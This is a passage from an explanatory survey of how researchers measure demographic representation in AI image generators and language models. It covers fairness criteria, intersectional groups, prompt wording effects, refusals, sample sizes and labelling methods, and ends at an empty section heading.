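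Jalal and colleagues prove that a program can satisfy the criterion for every possible list of groups only if it reconstructs every picture perfectly. A designer who wants to meet the criterion when working from blurred pictures must therefore know the groups in advance. Jalal and colleagues also show that for any one list of non-overlapping groups, some reweighting of the groups will satisfy the criterion.

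The criterion also does not measure which group people are assigned to when the program gets them wrong. Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods*, give an example of a program that gets half of every group right and turns everyone it gets wrong from outside group 1 into a member of group 1. With seven groups of equal size, all the success rates are equal, but group 1 makes up half of the output.

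### Why sampling from the posterior works

The posterior is the probability of each possible original, given the blurred picture. Jalal and colleagues illustrate it with animals. Suppose 80 percent of the animals are dogs and 20 percent are cats, and a picture of a cat is twice as likely as a picture of a dog to blur into a particular smudge. By Bayes' rule,

$$\Pr(\text{dog} \mid y) = \frac{0.8 \times 1}{0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 2} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

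A program that always gives the most probable answer will return a dog for this smudge. If no other smudge is more cat-like, it will never return a cat. *Posterior sampling* instead draws a picture at random according to the posterior, so it returns a dog two thirds of the time and a cat one third of the time.

These are exactly the probabilities that conditional proportional representation requires. The argument works for any group, because the reconstruction and the original have the same distribution once the smudge is known. The program therefore doesn't need a list of groups. Jalal and colleagues call this property *obliviousness* and prove that posterior sampling is the only method that meets the criterion for every list at once. Averaging over all smudges gives proportional representation too.

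The guarantee holds only if the program has the true distribution of faces, but a real program has only what it learned from training pictures. If those pictures are skewed, its posterior will be too. The method also can't help someone who wants equal shares in an unequal population, since it is designed to match the population's actual shares.

### Right shares, wrong animals

Jalal and colleagues tested both programs on 125 cats and 500 dogs, using models trained on the same 20-to-80 mix. The table gives the results for pictures reduced to 4 by 4 pixels.

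| Method | Cats returned as dogs | Dogs returned as cats | Cats in the output | Cats' share of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PULSE | 110 of 125 | 25 of 500 | 15 + 25 = 40 | 6% |
| Posterior sampling | 94 of 125 | 110 of 500 | 31 + 110 = 141 | 23% |

PULSE reduced the share of cats from 20 percent to 6 percent. Posterior sampling kept the share near 20 percent, but it turned 75 percent of the cats into dogs, and most of the cats in its output had started as dogs.

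A program that ignored the picture and returned a cat 20 percent of the time would get about 25 of the 125 cats right, compared with 31 for posterior sampling. So at this resolution, posterior sampling produced good group shares with almost no information about which animals were cats. With 8 by 8 pixels, the number of cats it got right nearly doubled to 55, while the cats' share stayed close to 20 percent, at 18 percent. An evaluator who saw only the share would have missed the improvement.

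The smaller group also had the higher error rate, 75 percent for cats against 22 percent for dogs. This is unavoidable if the shares are to stay right, because as many cats must be mistaken for dogs as dogs for cats, and the same number of errors is a larger fraction of the smaller group. Jalal and colleagues prove more generally that when one group is a majority and the blur can hide who belongs to it, no method achieves both proportional representation and representation demographic parity. They acknowledge that their preferred criterion conflicts with the view that historically oppressed minorities deserve particular attention.

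Laszkiewicz and colleagues later tested posterior sampling, PULSE and three other approaches on human faces. None passed their statistical tests of fairness. When they switched to training data with a skewed racial mix, posterior sampling's fairness scores changed little, but the method that had been the fairest became the least fair.

### Balanced attributes, unbalanced combinations

A set of pictures can be balanced by gender and by race but still leave out some combinations of the two. If a generator produces 50 pictures of White men and 50 of Black women, half of the people are women and half are Black, but there are no Black men or White women. Researchers call groups defined by several attributes at once *intersectional*. Producing 25 pictures of each of the four combinations would represent these groups equally, and would also balance gender and race separately.

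Oesterling and colleagues found a milder version in image search. Averaged over ten searches, an ordinary method returned 32 percent women and 24 percent Indian people, more than the 20 percent that an even split across five racial categories would give. Yet only 2.8 percent of the results were Indian women, while 21.2 percent were Indian men. The researchers' own method returned exactly 50 percent women and 20 percent of each race, but White men still averaged 7.8 percent and White women 12.2 percent, rather than 10 percent each.

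Wei and colleagues looked at 24 combinations of gender, race and age. On average, a generator had 16.5 combinations that each made up less than 1 percent of its faces. They pay special attention to young Black women, who averaged 1.3 percent of the output. Four of the eight generators showed none, but those four showed hardly any Black people, so a count by race alone would have revealed the problem.

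Stable Diffusion 3.5 is a better example of what such a count can miss. Its faces were 97 percent young, 17 percent female and 14 percent Black. If these attributes were independent, 2.3 percent of the faces would have been young Black women, but only 0.6 percent were. Wan2.1 was the only generator above the researchers' world benchmark of 5.3 percent, but its share of 6.4 percent was also lower than the 9.3 percent expected from its separate shares. The benchmark is probably too low, because Wei and colleagues multiplied the world shares of young, female and Black people, although Africa's population is much younger than the world's.

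For pictures of several people, researchers must also choose whether to measure variety within each picture or across all of them. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* scores each picture by how evenly its faces are spread over eight combinations of race and gender. A picture of two people gets the top score if they belong to different combinations. A generator that always paired a White man with a White woman would therefore score perfectly while showing only two of the eight groups, although the paper's separate score for race would reveal the lack of racial variety.

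### Multi-group proportional representation

Counting every combination soon becomes impractical. Jung, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models*, cite a case in which 27 attributes produce more than 7 billion groups, almost one for every person alive. They adapted a score that Oesterling and colleagues had developed for image search. It reports the worst deviation over a whole family of groups:

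$$\text{MPR} = \sup_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \left| \mathbb{E}_{G}[c(X)] - \mathbb{E}_{R}[c(X)] \right|.$$

Here $G$ is the distribution of the generated pictures for a prompt, $R$ is the reference distribution, and each $c$ in the family $\mathcal{C}$ is a rule that gives every picture a number. The score is the largest gap, across all the rules, between a rule's average over the generated pictures and its average over the reference, so zero is a perfect match. The score can measure either equal shares or shares that match a real population, depending on the reference chosen.

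The family of rules determines which combinations of attributes count. One option is decision trees that use up to $\ell$ yes-or-no attributes and output $+1$ or $-1$. Jung and colleagues show that an evaluator can handle these without testing every tree. For each set of $\ell$ attributes, the evaluator adds up the absolute differences between the generated and reference shares of every combination, then keeps the largest total across the sets.

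In the example of White men and Black women, with a reference of 25 percent for each combination, trees that use one attribute give a score of 0. Trees that use two give

$$|0.5-0.25| + |0-0.25| + |0-0.25| + |0.5-0.25| = 1.$$

The rule responsible assigns $+1$ to White men and Black women and $-1$ to everyone else. Its average is 1 over the generated pictures and 0 over the reference.

Another option is to use linear rules, which add up weighted attributes. They are quicker to compute because the score is just the distance between the average attributes of the two sets. But when each picture has only separate labels for gender and race, that distance is 0 in this example, so the score misses combinations altogether. Oesterling and colleagues used linear rules in their main experiments, which may explain why the separate attributes in their search results balanced exactly but the combinations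 didn't.

More complex families need more data. Oesterling and colleagues prove that a reference set of

$$m \ge \frac{32V + \ln(2M/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

pictures is enough to keep the error below $\epsilon$ on $M$ searches, except with probability $\delta$. $V$ is the family's VC dimension, a measure of its complexity. For all yes-or-no rules on 14 combined groups (seven races and two genders), $V$ is 14. An error of 0.1 on one search, with 95 percent confidence, then requires about 45,000 pictures. Splitting each group into young and old doubles this to about 90,000. The researchers describe the bound as conservative.

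Jung and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures per test and estimated the random variation in the score by resampling them, which typically gave a standard deviation of about 0.01. This figure understates the effect of chance, which also pushes the score up because differences between shares count as positive in either direction. With 14 groups and 1,000 pictures, even a perfectly balanced generator would score about 0.09 on the decision-tree measure.

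In tests, the score showed large gaps for words such as "attractive" and "terrorist". For "terrorist", the image generator SDXL scored 0.47 with one attribute and 0.79 with three (male, Indian and Middle Eastern). Allowing the tree more attributes can never lower the score, so a rise alone means little, but this one is large. For "attractive", the score rose only from 0.73 to 0.77, which suggests a single attribute, whether the person looked White, accounted for most of the gap.

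Jung and colleagues also retrained an older model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, to reduce the score on a set of occupations. The average fell from 1.18 to 0.08 for gender alone, and from 1.89 to 0.25 for gender, age and race together. FairDiffusion, which they set up to correct only gender, reached 0.27 on gender but 1.32 on all three attributes. The comparison favours their retraining method, which used the same score in training as in the test, but it still shows that balancing gender did little for the other attributes.

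The choice of reference can still change how representative the output appears. When Jung and colleagues asked for a programmer of ENIAC, an early American computer whose programmers were women, FairDiffusion's output was only 0.03 from an even split of men and women, but 0.32 from a reference based on the top 100 Google Images results. They describe that reference as women-only. But an evenly split output would be at least 0.5 from an all-female reference, so the search results must have included a good number of people whom the classifier labelled as men.

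## Writing the prompts and drawing the sample

Once evaluators have a target and a list of groups, they need outputs to count. The early GANs took no prompt, so an evaluator could sample from one and report a single share of women. A model that takes prompts has a different share for every prompt, and each share also depends on settings such as how much randomness the model uses. Any figure for the model as a whole is an average over prompts that somebody chose:

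$$\pi_a = \sum_x w_x \, \pi_{a \mid x,s}.$$

Here $\pi_{a \mid x,s}$ is the share of group $a$ in the model's outputs for prompt $x$ under settings $s$, and $w_x$ is the weight of that prompt in the average. Equal weights are simple, but users surely ask for some things far more often than others.

Averages can also hide opposite skews. *A Unified Debiasing Approach for Vision-Language Models across Modalities and Tasks* (2024) gives the example of a model that always shows nurses and dancers as women, and doctors and engineers as men. If the four occupations are weighted equally, women make up 50 percent of the people it shows.

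### Small changes in wording

In 2023, Teo and colleagues asked an early version of Stable Diffusion for "a photo with the face of" someone, and ended the prompt in four ways that mean nearly the same thing. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, labelled about 2,000 of the pictures by hand. Four people judged each picture, and they agreed unanimously 99 percent of the time. The paper's first class is female, so these are shares of women:

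| End of the prompt | Women |
|---|---|
| an individual | 18.6% |
| one person | 22.6% |
| a human being | 26.2% |
| a person | 54.8% |

An evaluator would have found nearly equal shares of men and women with the prompt "a person", but more than three men for every woman with "one person". The gap of 32 percentage points is too large to be due to chance in samples of this size.

The researchers also compared prompts using the same random seeds, the numbers that set a generator's starting noise. With the seed held constant, changing "one person" to "a person" sometimes changed the gender of the face but not the pose, so the wording must have caused the change.

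Longer prompts shift the shares too. *Aligned but Stereotypical* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) tested eight image generators on 1,024 prompts at four levels of detail, from a bare occupation to a long description. Even counting only attributes that the prompt left open, the outputs moved further from an even split as the prompts grew more detailed. For example, "a female civil engineer" often produced white women with blond hair.

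### One model, opposite verdicts

In *Position*, Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026) ran a controlled test of how much the choice of prompts matters, questioning one language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in different ways. Every prompt described someone as a man or a woman and as Christian or Muslim, giving four groups. Because the prompt fixed the group, the researchers could not measure group shares, so they counted responses that contained any of 12 words they treated as signs of stereotyping, such as "submissive", "aggressive" and "quiet".

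They used four prompt families, meaning sets of prompts that ask for the same kind of content in different words. One family asked for a profile of a job applicant, another for a story, the third for an account of a workplace incident, and the last for a hiring memo. The full grid was

$$4 \text{ groups} \times 4 \text{ occupations} \times 4 \text{ families} \times 5 \text{ paraphrases} \times 2 \text{ randomness settings} \times 5 \text{ seeds} = 3{,}200 \text{ responses.}$$

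Their rule flagged any group whose rate was above 5 percent.

| Prompt family | Christian men | Muslim men | Christian women | Muslim women | Groups flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job applicant | 6.5% | 1.5% | 3.0% | 0.5% | 1 |
| Story | 21.0% | 23.0% | 18.5% | 13.5% | 4 |
| Workplace incident | 4.0% | 13.0% | 1.5% | 6.0% | 2 |
| Hiring memo | 0.5% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 1.0% | 0 |

An auditor would have flagged every group using only the stories and no group using only the memos. The worst-affected group was Christian men in the applicant profiles and Muslim men in the other three families.

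The gap between stories and memos is too large to be chance, but part of it may arise because "quiet", "emotional" and "traditional" are ordinary words in fiction and because the stories were longer than the other responses. The high rate may therefore reflect the genre more than prejudice in the model, which is still a good reason not to rely on a single prompt family.

The closer pass-or-fail results are much less certain. Each cell in the table covers 200 responses, so the failing rate of 6.5 percent is 13 responses and the passing rate of 4 percent is 8. In a smaller run with fixed prompts, changing only the seed moved the worst group's rate between 9.4 and 12.5 percent. The paper describes 32 responses per group for each seed, so those rates differ by one response (three versus four), which is better evidence of a small sample than of an unstable model.

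The randomness setting can also change the results. In another experiment, Vladimirova and colleagues told a model from the French company Mistral that one of two people, Philippe and Elena, was a top manager and the other an assistant, and asked which was which. With one particular hint and low randomness, the model picked Elena as manager in 50 percent of responses and Philippe in 26 percent. With more randomness, it picked Elena in 26 percent and Philippe in 28 percent. With only 50 responses per setting, Philippe led by a single response, 14 to 13, so it is safer to say that Elena's lead disappeared than to call this a flipped verdict, as the researchers do.

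### Fairness Cards

Vladimirova and colleagues propose a standard form, called a Fairness Card, to make such choices visible. It would accompany the release of a model or product, or any paper that claims to have improved fairness. Each of its eight mandatory fields guards against a different mistake.

| Field | What it records | What it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Model and system | version, date, and whether the test used the bare model or the product | applying a result to a different version or product |
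| Intended use | users, risky settings, excluded uses | citing a test of story-writing as evidence about hiring |
| Scope and harms | which harms the test covers | calling a model fair after checking one kind of harm |
| Attributes and groups | the groups, how labellers assigned them, and required combinations | balancing gender and race but missing Black women |
| Protocol | prompts, paraphrases, seeds, sample size, settings, treatment of refusals | reporting only the flattering prompts, or a count nobody can repeat |
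| Metrics and decision rules | labeller, score, pass mark | moving the pass mark after seeing the results |
| Mitigations and trade-offs | changes made to the model and their side effects | replacing biased answers with refusals and calling it progress |
| Monitoring | tests after release, updates to the card | relying on an old result after the product has changed |

A card for an academic paper can be short, but a company has more to disclose because its hidden instructions and filters also affect the result.

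Disclosure does not make a test good. The researchers acknowledge that a company could game the card by choosing convenient prompts, and that the card doesn't settle which groups or harms matter. They want evaluators to register the pass mark in advance or justify it. Registering the prompts in advance would also be sensible, because otherwise a company could try twenty prompt families and publish an accurate card for the one with the best results. Their own card for Qwen omits a margin of error. It flags the applicant prompts and clears the memos, although the two worst groups differ by only five responses in 200.

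### The model and the product

Most people use a served system, which is a model plus hidden instructions, prompt rewriting, filters and refusals. When someone asks a commercial image generator for "a doctor", a language model may first turn those two words into a paragraph and pass only that paragraph to the image model.

Group shares can change when a language model rewrites the user's prompt before the image is generated. *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (2025) examined the rewritten prompts of OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and found that they often specified gender, race, ethnicity and age. If the rewriting adds "a Hispanic woman" to a request for a doctor, the skew or balance in the pictures comes largely from the language model. An evaluator who tests only the image model will miss this effect, and testing only the finished product won't show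 which part to fix.

Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, separated the effect of prompt rewriting from that of the image generator. They collected rewritten prompts from OpenAI's GPT-Image and gave both the originals and the rewritten versions to two open image generators that do no rewriting. The rewriting made the pictures more stereotyped. The study was about cultural stereotypes, and this part covered only English prompts, but the same comparison would work for the shares of demographic groups.

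With open models, researchers can also remove the hidden instructions. When Park and colleagues did so, the models' internal representations of neutral prompts became less strongly associated with gender. The study also found that generators that use a language model to interpret prompts were more skewed than those that don't, but this is weaker evidence because the two sets of generators differ in other ways too. The demographics in the interpreted text matched those in the pictures only 64 percent of the time, so the image model evidently still has a large influence.

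For closed products, an evaluator can at least record the date and save the rewritten prompts. Urman and colleagues note that evaluators can see these prompts through the companies' programming interfaces but not on their websites.

### Refusals that vanish from the count

An evaluator who asks for 1,000 pictures may receive only 800. Shares calculated from those 800 can mislead because refusals are seldom spread evenly across prompts. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotypes in image generators, found that Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2 percent of requests. The rate was 44.0 percent for prompts about race and 19.0 percent for prompts about professions. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 returned no image for 0.3 percent of requests, so the two models' average scores are based on different sets of prompts.

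Missing pictures can greatly affect the result. Suppose a model returns no picture for 21.2 percent of requests, and half of the pictures it does return show women. If it had answered every request, the share of women could have been anywhere from 39 to 61 percent, depending on who would have appeared in the missing pictures. The 50 percent figure is correct for the pictures users see, but it may not be the share the underlying model would produce.

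Retrying refused prompts has a similar effect. Urman and colleagues retried them up to five times and recorded a prompt as blocked only if every attempt failed, so a user who tries once will meet more refusals than they recorded. By their count, DALL-E 3 blocked 152 of 8,960 prompts, disproportionately political ones about non-Western or authoritarian countries.

Adding refusals back into a bias score doesn't solve the problem either. Kashif, Sadek and Gunes (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, applied seven bias-measuring tools to two sets of 360 chatbot responses. All the refusals came from one of the three chatbots, which refused North Korean prompts about twice as often as American ones. A tool based on a word list scored refusals as unbiased, so including them made the gap between nationalities look smaller. None of the seven tools detected the difference in refusal rates. Evaluators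 should report refusals separately, for each group or type of prompt.

### Searching for prompts that expose bias

People who write test prompts by hand tend to write about occupations, and developers may train their models to do well on those prompts. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that looks for less obvious prompts.

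A language model, instructed not to mention gender, writes a prompt piece by piece. At each step the program considers several continuations and has Stable Diffusion begin a few pictures for each. Small classifiers read the image model's internal activity and estimate how likely the pictures are to show, say, a man. The program keeps the continuations with the highest score

$$J(a, x) = \log P(x) + \lambda \log \hat{P}(a \mid x),$$

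where $P(x)$ is how natural the language model finds prompt $x$, and $\hat{P}(a \mid x)$ is the estimated chance that a picture shows group $a$. A larger $\lambda$ favours skewed pictures over natural wording. The researchers then generated new pictures to measure the result, so they didn't simply count the lucky draws that had guided the search.

Some small additions to the prompt had large effects. Stable Diffusion 1.5 showed men 58 percent of the time for "artist", but 79 percent when the prompt added "focusing intently". The search also found skewed results in a version of the model that other researchers had retrained to reduce bias. Hand-written occupation prompts gave 49 percent men, close to an equal split, but the search found prompts that gave 76 percent.

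The search's advantage over simpler methods varied. On the retrained model, simply asking a language model for subtly biased prompts gave 73 percent men, within the margin of error of the search's result. When the search looked for prompts that favour women, it reached only 42 percent women on that model, below the 51 percent from hand-written prompts. On a second debiased model, however, the search found prompts that gave 67 percent men, compared with 46 percent for the simpler method.

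Some of the prompts are also arguably not neutral. The researchers removed those that revealed gender, but one of their published examples describes a doctor devoted to "her patient's well-being", and another describes an engineer in a red dress. Even with neutral prompts, this kind of search finds a model's worst cases and doesn't show how often users write similar prompts. The search also needs access to the model's internal activity, so outsiders can't run it on a closed product, though they could try the resulting prompts there.

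### Occupations, surnames and places as proxies for race

Mucher and colleagues wrote prompts that never mention race but for which official statistics give an expected racial mix. They used three templates: "A person who works as a [occupation]", "A person from [geographic area]" and "A person with the last name [surname]". Each prompt also specifies a plain portrait in the style of an identity photo, which makes the faces easier to label. They wrote 50 prompts of each type and generated 100 images per prompt with each of three image generators, for a total of 45,000 images.

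The idea comes from American anti-discrimination law. Direct proof of intent is rare, so courts have long accepted indirect evidence, such as a lender's treatment of certain neighbourhoods. The researchers argue that an audit requiring fixed racial shares could conflict with the Supreme Court's rejection of "racial balancing", whereas a comparison with census figures only reports facts and leaves institutions to decide what is fair.

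Because each prompt has its own reference, this method can show whether a model responds sensibly to "a person from Baltimore", which an overall average can't. Google's Imagen 4 Fast, for instance, underrepresented Black people relative to the census for every prompt where their census share was above 5 percent.

The score for each prompt is half the sum of the absolute differences between each group's generated and census shares, so 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap. All three generators scored below 0.1 on surnames closely tied to a national origin, such as Schmidt, Chen and Kim. Scores that low can be close to the best possible, because the shares in a sample vary by chance. If the true shares of five groups were 60, 19, 13, 6 and 2 percent, a generator that produced each group with exactly those probabilities would still score about 0.06 on 100 images.

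For each racial group, the researchers picked occupations, places and surnames in which that group is especially common, so the averages describe those 150 prompts rather than ordinary use. Asking for an identity photo may also affect who appears.

### How many images are enough

Even with fixed prompts and settings, a count is only an estimate. If the true share is $p$ and the evaluator draws $n$ independent images, the measured share will fall within

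$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

of the true one about 95 percent of the time.

| Images | Margin if the true share is 50% | Margin if the true share is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points | ±4.3 points |
| 400 | ±4.9 points | ±2.1 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | ±1.4 points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many images. Published audits vary widely in how many images they generate per prompt. In a table of earlier work, Mucher and colleagues list one audit with 6 images for each of 1,016 prompts, another with 30 for each of 146, and a third with 10,000 for each of 40. If the true share is 50 percent, the margins of error for a single prompt are roughly 40, 18 and 1 percentage points.

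Each batch also needs newly generated images. Teo and colleagues calculated their intervals from 30 batches of 400 images for each prompt, but they drew the batches from a pool of about 2,000 labelled pictures for all four prompts, so the same pictures appeared repeatedly. This was reasonable for checking a classifier against human labels on the same pictures, but the intervals are too narrow for estimating each group's share of the image model's output. Fixing the seeds makes a count repeatable but no more precise, because ten fixed seeds still give only ten draws.

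Small groups need larger samples. For a group with a 5 percent target, a margin of 4.3 points is nearly as large as the target itself. In audits of 100 images, a model that meets the target exactly will show the group two times or fewer about 12 percent of the time, and a model that shows the group half as often as it should will show it five times or more about 11 percent of the time. With 30 images, a model that meets the target will miss the group completely about one time in five. Measuring a 5 percent share to within 1 point takes about 1,800 images.

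Auditing many occupations at once makes false alarms more likely. Suppose a model generates women 50 percent of the time for each of 100 occupations, and an evaluator draws 100 images per occupation. About five occupations will fall outside the 9.8-point margin by chance, and the most lopsided will typically have 63 or 64 images of one gender. A report that highlights the most lopsided occupation could therefore make a balanced model look biased. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent allowance for false alarms by the number of occupations. This widens the margin to 17.4 points, and getting it back to 9.8 takes about 315 images per occupation instead of 100.

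Some scores make this noise look like bias. *A Unified Debiasing Approach for Vision-Language Models across Modalities and Tasks* generates ten images per profession, takes the share of whichever gender is more common, and averages over professions. A model that generated both genders with equal probability would score about 62 percent, not 50, because ten images seldom split evenly by chance. With 100 images per profession, it would score about 54 percent. Adding more professions makes the score less variable but doesn't lower it.

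An evaluator with a fixed budget also has to choose between more prompts and more images per prompt. For $m$ prompts with $n$ images each, the standard error of the average share is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{mn}},$$

where $\sigma_b$ is how much the true share varies from prompt to prompt and $\sigma_w$ is the variation among images from the same prompt. More images per prompt reduce only the second term. The four Stable Diffusion prompts above give a $\sigma_b$ of about 16 points. If other wordings vary as much, 400 images spread over 4 prompts give a standard error of 8.5 points, while the same 400 images spread over 40 prompts give 3.4. Four wordings are a thin basis for that estimate, and ten images are too few to judge any one prompt. But for a claim about a whole prompt family, new wordings are usually worth more than new images.

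## Labelling the people in generated images

To measure what share of the doctors in a model's images are women, an evaluator first has to label each doctor's gender. The people in generated images aren't real and can't report their own gender, ancestry or age, so the labels record only perceived attributes.

This limits what anyone can claim. "Women made up 30 percent of the doctors" means that a particular labeller labelled 30 percent of the pictures "female", which is why Wei and colleagues write of "male-coded" faces. The limit matters less here than in a study of real people, because if pictures affect beliefs about who becomes a doctor, they do so through how the doctors look. But viewers can differ about how a doctor looks, and a program's labels are useful only if they match viewers' own.

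Labellers are also hard to check, because there is no record of the right answer. Some researchers name a group in the prompt, such as "a Black woman", and count a label as correct if it matches. This takes little effort, but the generator may not have followed the prompt. Faces generated this way may also be more typical of their group than those generated when the prompt doesn't name one. Other researchers check the labeller against labels from people, who sometimes disagree with each other.

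### Human annotators

People agree almost completely about the gender of a clearly visible generated face, as the workers who labelled Teo and colleagues' pictures did. Race is harder. Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues (2026), in *EquiSteer*, had two members of their laboratory label 600 pictures of people in eight professions, 200 each for gender, race and eyeglasses. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

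$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the fraction of pictures on which two annotators agree and $p_e$ is the fraction on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

The two annotators' gender labels had a kappa of 0.98 for pictures from the image generator SDXL and 1.00 for pictures from another generator, SANA. The annotators agreed less on race, which had five categories. They chose the same race for about 79 percent of the SDXL pictures and 80 percent of the SANA pictures, which gives kappas of 0.71 and 0.73.

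The result is similar for photographs of real people. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) labels the people in about 400 million web images that developers use to train image models. Two annotators checked a sample of 648 images using seven racial and ethnic categories, and agreed with a kappa of 0.654. The researchers' classifier agreed with the annotators almost as well, with an average kappa of 0.638. It could not have scored much higher, because the annotators disagreed with each other on some images.

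Annotators in Girrbach and colleagues' sample often disagreed over who was White, Latino or Middle Eastern, and over who was East Asian or Southeast Asian. The 19 raters in Wei and colleagues' study were good at recognising Black, Asian and White faces, but labelled Middle Eastern faces "Indian" more often than "Middle Eastern". Wei and colleagues conclude that nobody can reliably separate Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces by sight. That conclusion may be too strong. The raters joined through snowball sampling, in which participants bring in people they know, and the study didn't test whether raters from Latin America or the Middle East would do better. It also treated the group named in the prompt as the correct label, although some generators drew Indian faces that closely resembled Latino ones.

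### Skin tone as an alternative to race

Skin tone is closer to what a picture shows than race is, and annotators can label it using a scale. The Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists devised to describe how skin reacts to sunlight, has six types. The newer Monk scale has ten shades and is meant to cover dark skin in more detail. Annotators who pick a shade don't have to guess a person's ancestry. The shades are also ordered, so picking a neighbouring shade by mistake is a less serious error than confusing two racial categories.

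The order of the shades also affects how agreement should be measured. If two annotators choose neighbouring shades on a ten-shade scale, ordinary kappa counts this as a disagreement, although the difference hardly matters. A fair comparison with race would use a version of kappa that penalizes large gaps more than small ones. None of the studies in this section had annotators rate the skin tone of generated people, so they give agreement figures only for race. Wei and colleagues name skin tone as a direction for future work.

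A skin-tone scale can't replace racial categories altogether. Many East Asian and White people have similar skin tones, so a generator could leave out East Asian people without changing its distribution of shades. Lighting also changes the apparent shade, so a generator that tends to produce dramatic shadows would seem to show darker skin. The scale is most useful when colour itself matters, as in pictures of rashes.

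### Face classifiers

A face classifier first finds the face and crops the picture around it. A neural network then gives a probability to each possible label, and the program keeps the most probable one. Developers train these networks on labelled photographs. People often assigned those labels by looking at the photographs, so the networks also learn to label people by appearance.

FairFace, trained on photographs chosen for a balance of race, gender and age, does well in most tests. On a standard set of real portraits, Wei and colleagues found it 97 percent accurate on gender and 90 percent on race. Its accuracy on age was lower, at 73 percent across three sets of photographs, but nearly all the errors were in a neighbouring age band. People also often can't tell teenagers from adults under 40 in generated pictures.

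FairFace is less reliable on race when the generated faces show emotions. When Wei and colleagues prompted for images of White people with particular expressions, FairFace labelled 80 percent of the disgusted faces White but only 70 percent of the happy ones. It rarely confused White and Asian faces, so it presumably labelled most of the remaining faces "Others", the category that includes Latino and Middle Eastern people. If the same happens with ordinary prompts, FairFace understates the share of White people.

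Other face classifiers have far higher error rates. In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) generated front-facing photos of Asian, Black and White women and men with two versions of Stable Diffusion, cropped the results to the face, and ran three classifiers on them. On neutral pictures from the older version, 2.1, the open-source program DeepFace labelled 99.6 percent of the men correctly but only 51.1 percent of the women, and only 32.5 percent of the Black women. FairFace labelled 96.8 percent of the women correctly on the same pictures, so most of them must have looked recognisably female, and the errors came mainly from DeepFace rather than the images.

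Errors this uneven would badly distort a count of men and women. If a generator produced equal numbers of these men and women, DeepFace would label about 26 percent of them as women. An evaluator who knows the error rates can correct for them, but the rates change with the prompt. When Doh and colleagues added "happy" to the prompt, DeepFace correctly labelled 68.7 percent of the women, compared with 11.3 percent when they added "unhappy". An evaluator using DeepFace to compare the two prompts would conclude that the generator drew far fewer women for "unhappy", even if it drew the same number for both.

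The rates also change with the generator. On neutral pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, DeepFace recognised 76.5 percent of the women and all of the men, so it would now label about 38 percent of an evenly split set as women. Doh and colleagues found that the newer model generates women who look younger, more polished and closer to its images for "attractive". They don't show that this is why DeepFace did better, but it seems likely, since DeepFace did worst on women whose prompts had negative words. If so, an evaluator could report progress towards equal shares when the share of women hadn't changed and they only looked more glamorous.

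### Matching pictures with captions

CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, wasn't built to classify faces. It turns pictures and captions into lists of numbers and places a picture close to captions that describe it. To use it as a labeller, an evaluator writes one caption per group, such as "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female", and picks the closest:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \; \cos\big(f(\text{picture}),\, g(\text{caption}_a)\big).$$

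Here $f$ and $g$ are the parts of CLIP that turn pictures and text into lists of numbers, and the cosine measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. The method needs no face detector or extra training, and an evaluator can add a group by writing another caption.

The drawback of that flexibility is that the result depends on the captions. Gaintseva and colleagues found that CLIP missed more than half of the people wearing eyeglasses in SDXL's pictures. They explain that CLIP tends to match these pictures to the more generic caption, "a photo of a person", which is also true of someone in glasses.

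CLIP agreed with each annotator on at least 97 percent of the pictures for gender, but only 48 to 55 percent for race. A larger comparison used labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o as the standard. Of the people GPT-4o labelled White, CLIP gave the same label to 26 percent in SDXL's pictures and 5 percent in SANA's. It often labelled the others Latino or Asian. Because both generators drew mostly White people, these errors made their output look more varied than it was. SDXL's shares of the five racial groups differed from an equal 20 percent by an average of 14.5 percentage points using CLIP's labels and 24.3 using GPT-4o's.

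### Asking a model about the picture

Visual question answering replaces the captions with a question, such as whether the person is wearing glasses. BLIP-VQA, a small model built for this task, gave the same eyeglasses label as GPT-4o on 94 percent of SDXL's pictures and 97 percent of SANA's. CLIP matched GPT-4o on 68 and 87 percent.

General-purpose multimodal models, which accept both pictures and text, can do the same job by choosing from a fixed list of answers. Gaintseva and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same labels as their two human annotators, including "uncertain". For gender, it agreed with each annotator on 99 to 100 percent of the pictures. For race, it agreed with one annotator 95 percent of the time and with the other 83 to 86 percent. The researchers take this as proof that GPT-4o can replace human labelling, and it is clearly much better than CLIP. But it agreed with each annotator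 more than they agreed with each other, and much more with one of them, so an audit that relies on it would label race roughly as that person does. GPT-4o is also more than two years old, and newer models may behave differently.

Girrbach and colleagues reduced the dependence on any one model by asking three, and mostly kept only the labels on which all three agreed. They then used the surviving examples to train a faster classifier for the whole collection. It was 97.2 percent accurate on gender in their own test set, compared with 95 and 90 percent on two collections that other researchers had labelled. The higher figure is probably flattering, because pictures on which three models agree tend to be easy ones. (The researchers suggest that mistakes in the labels of the second collection may explain its lower figure.)

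### Missing faces, crowds and drawings

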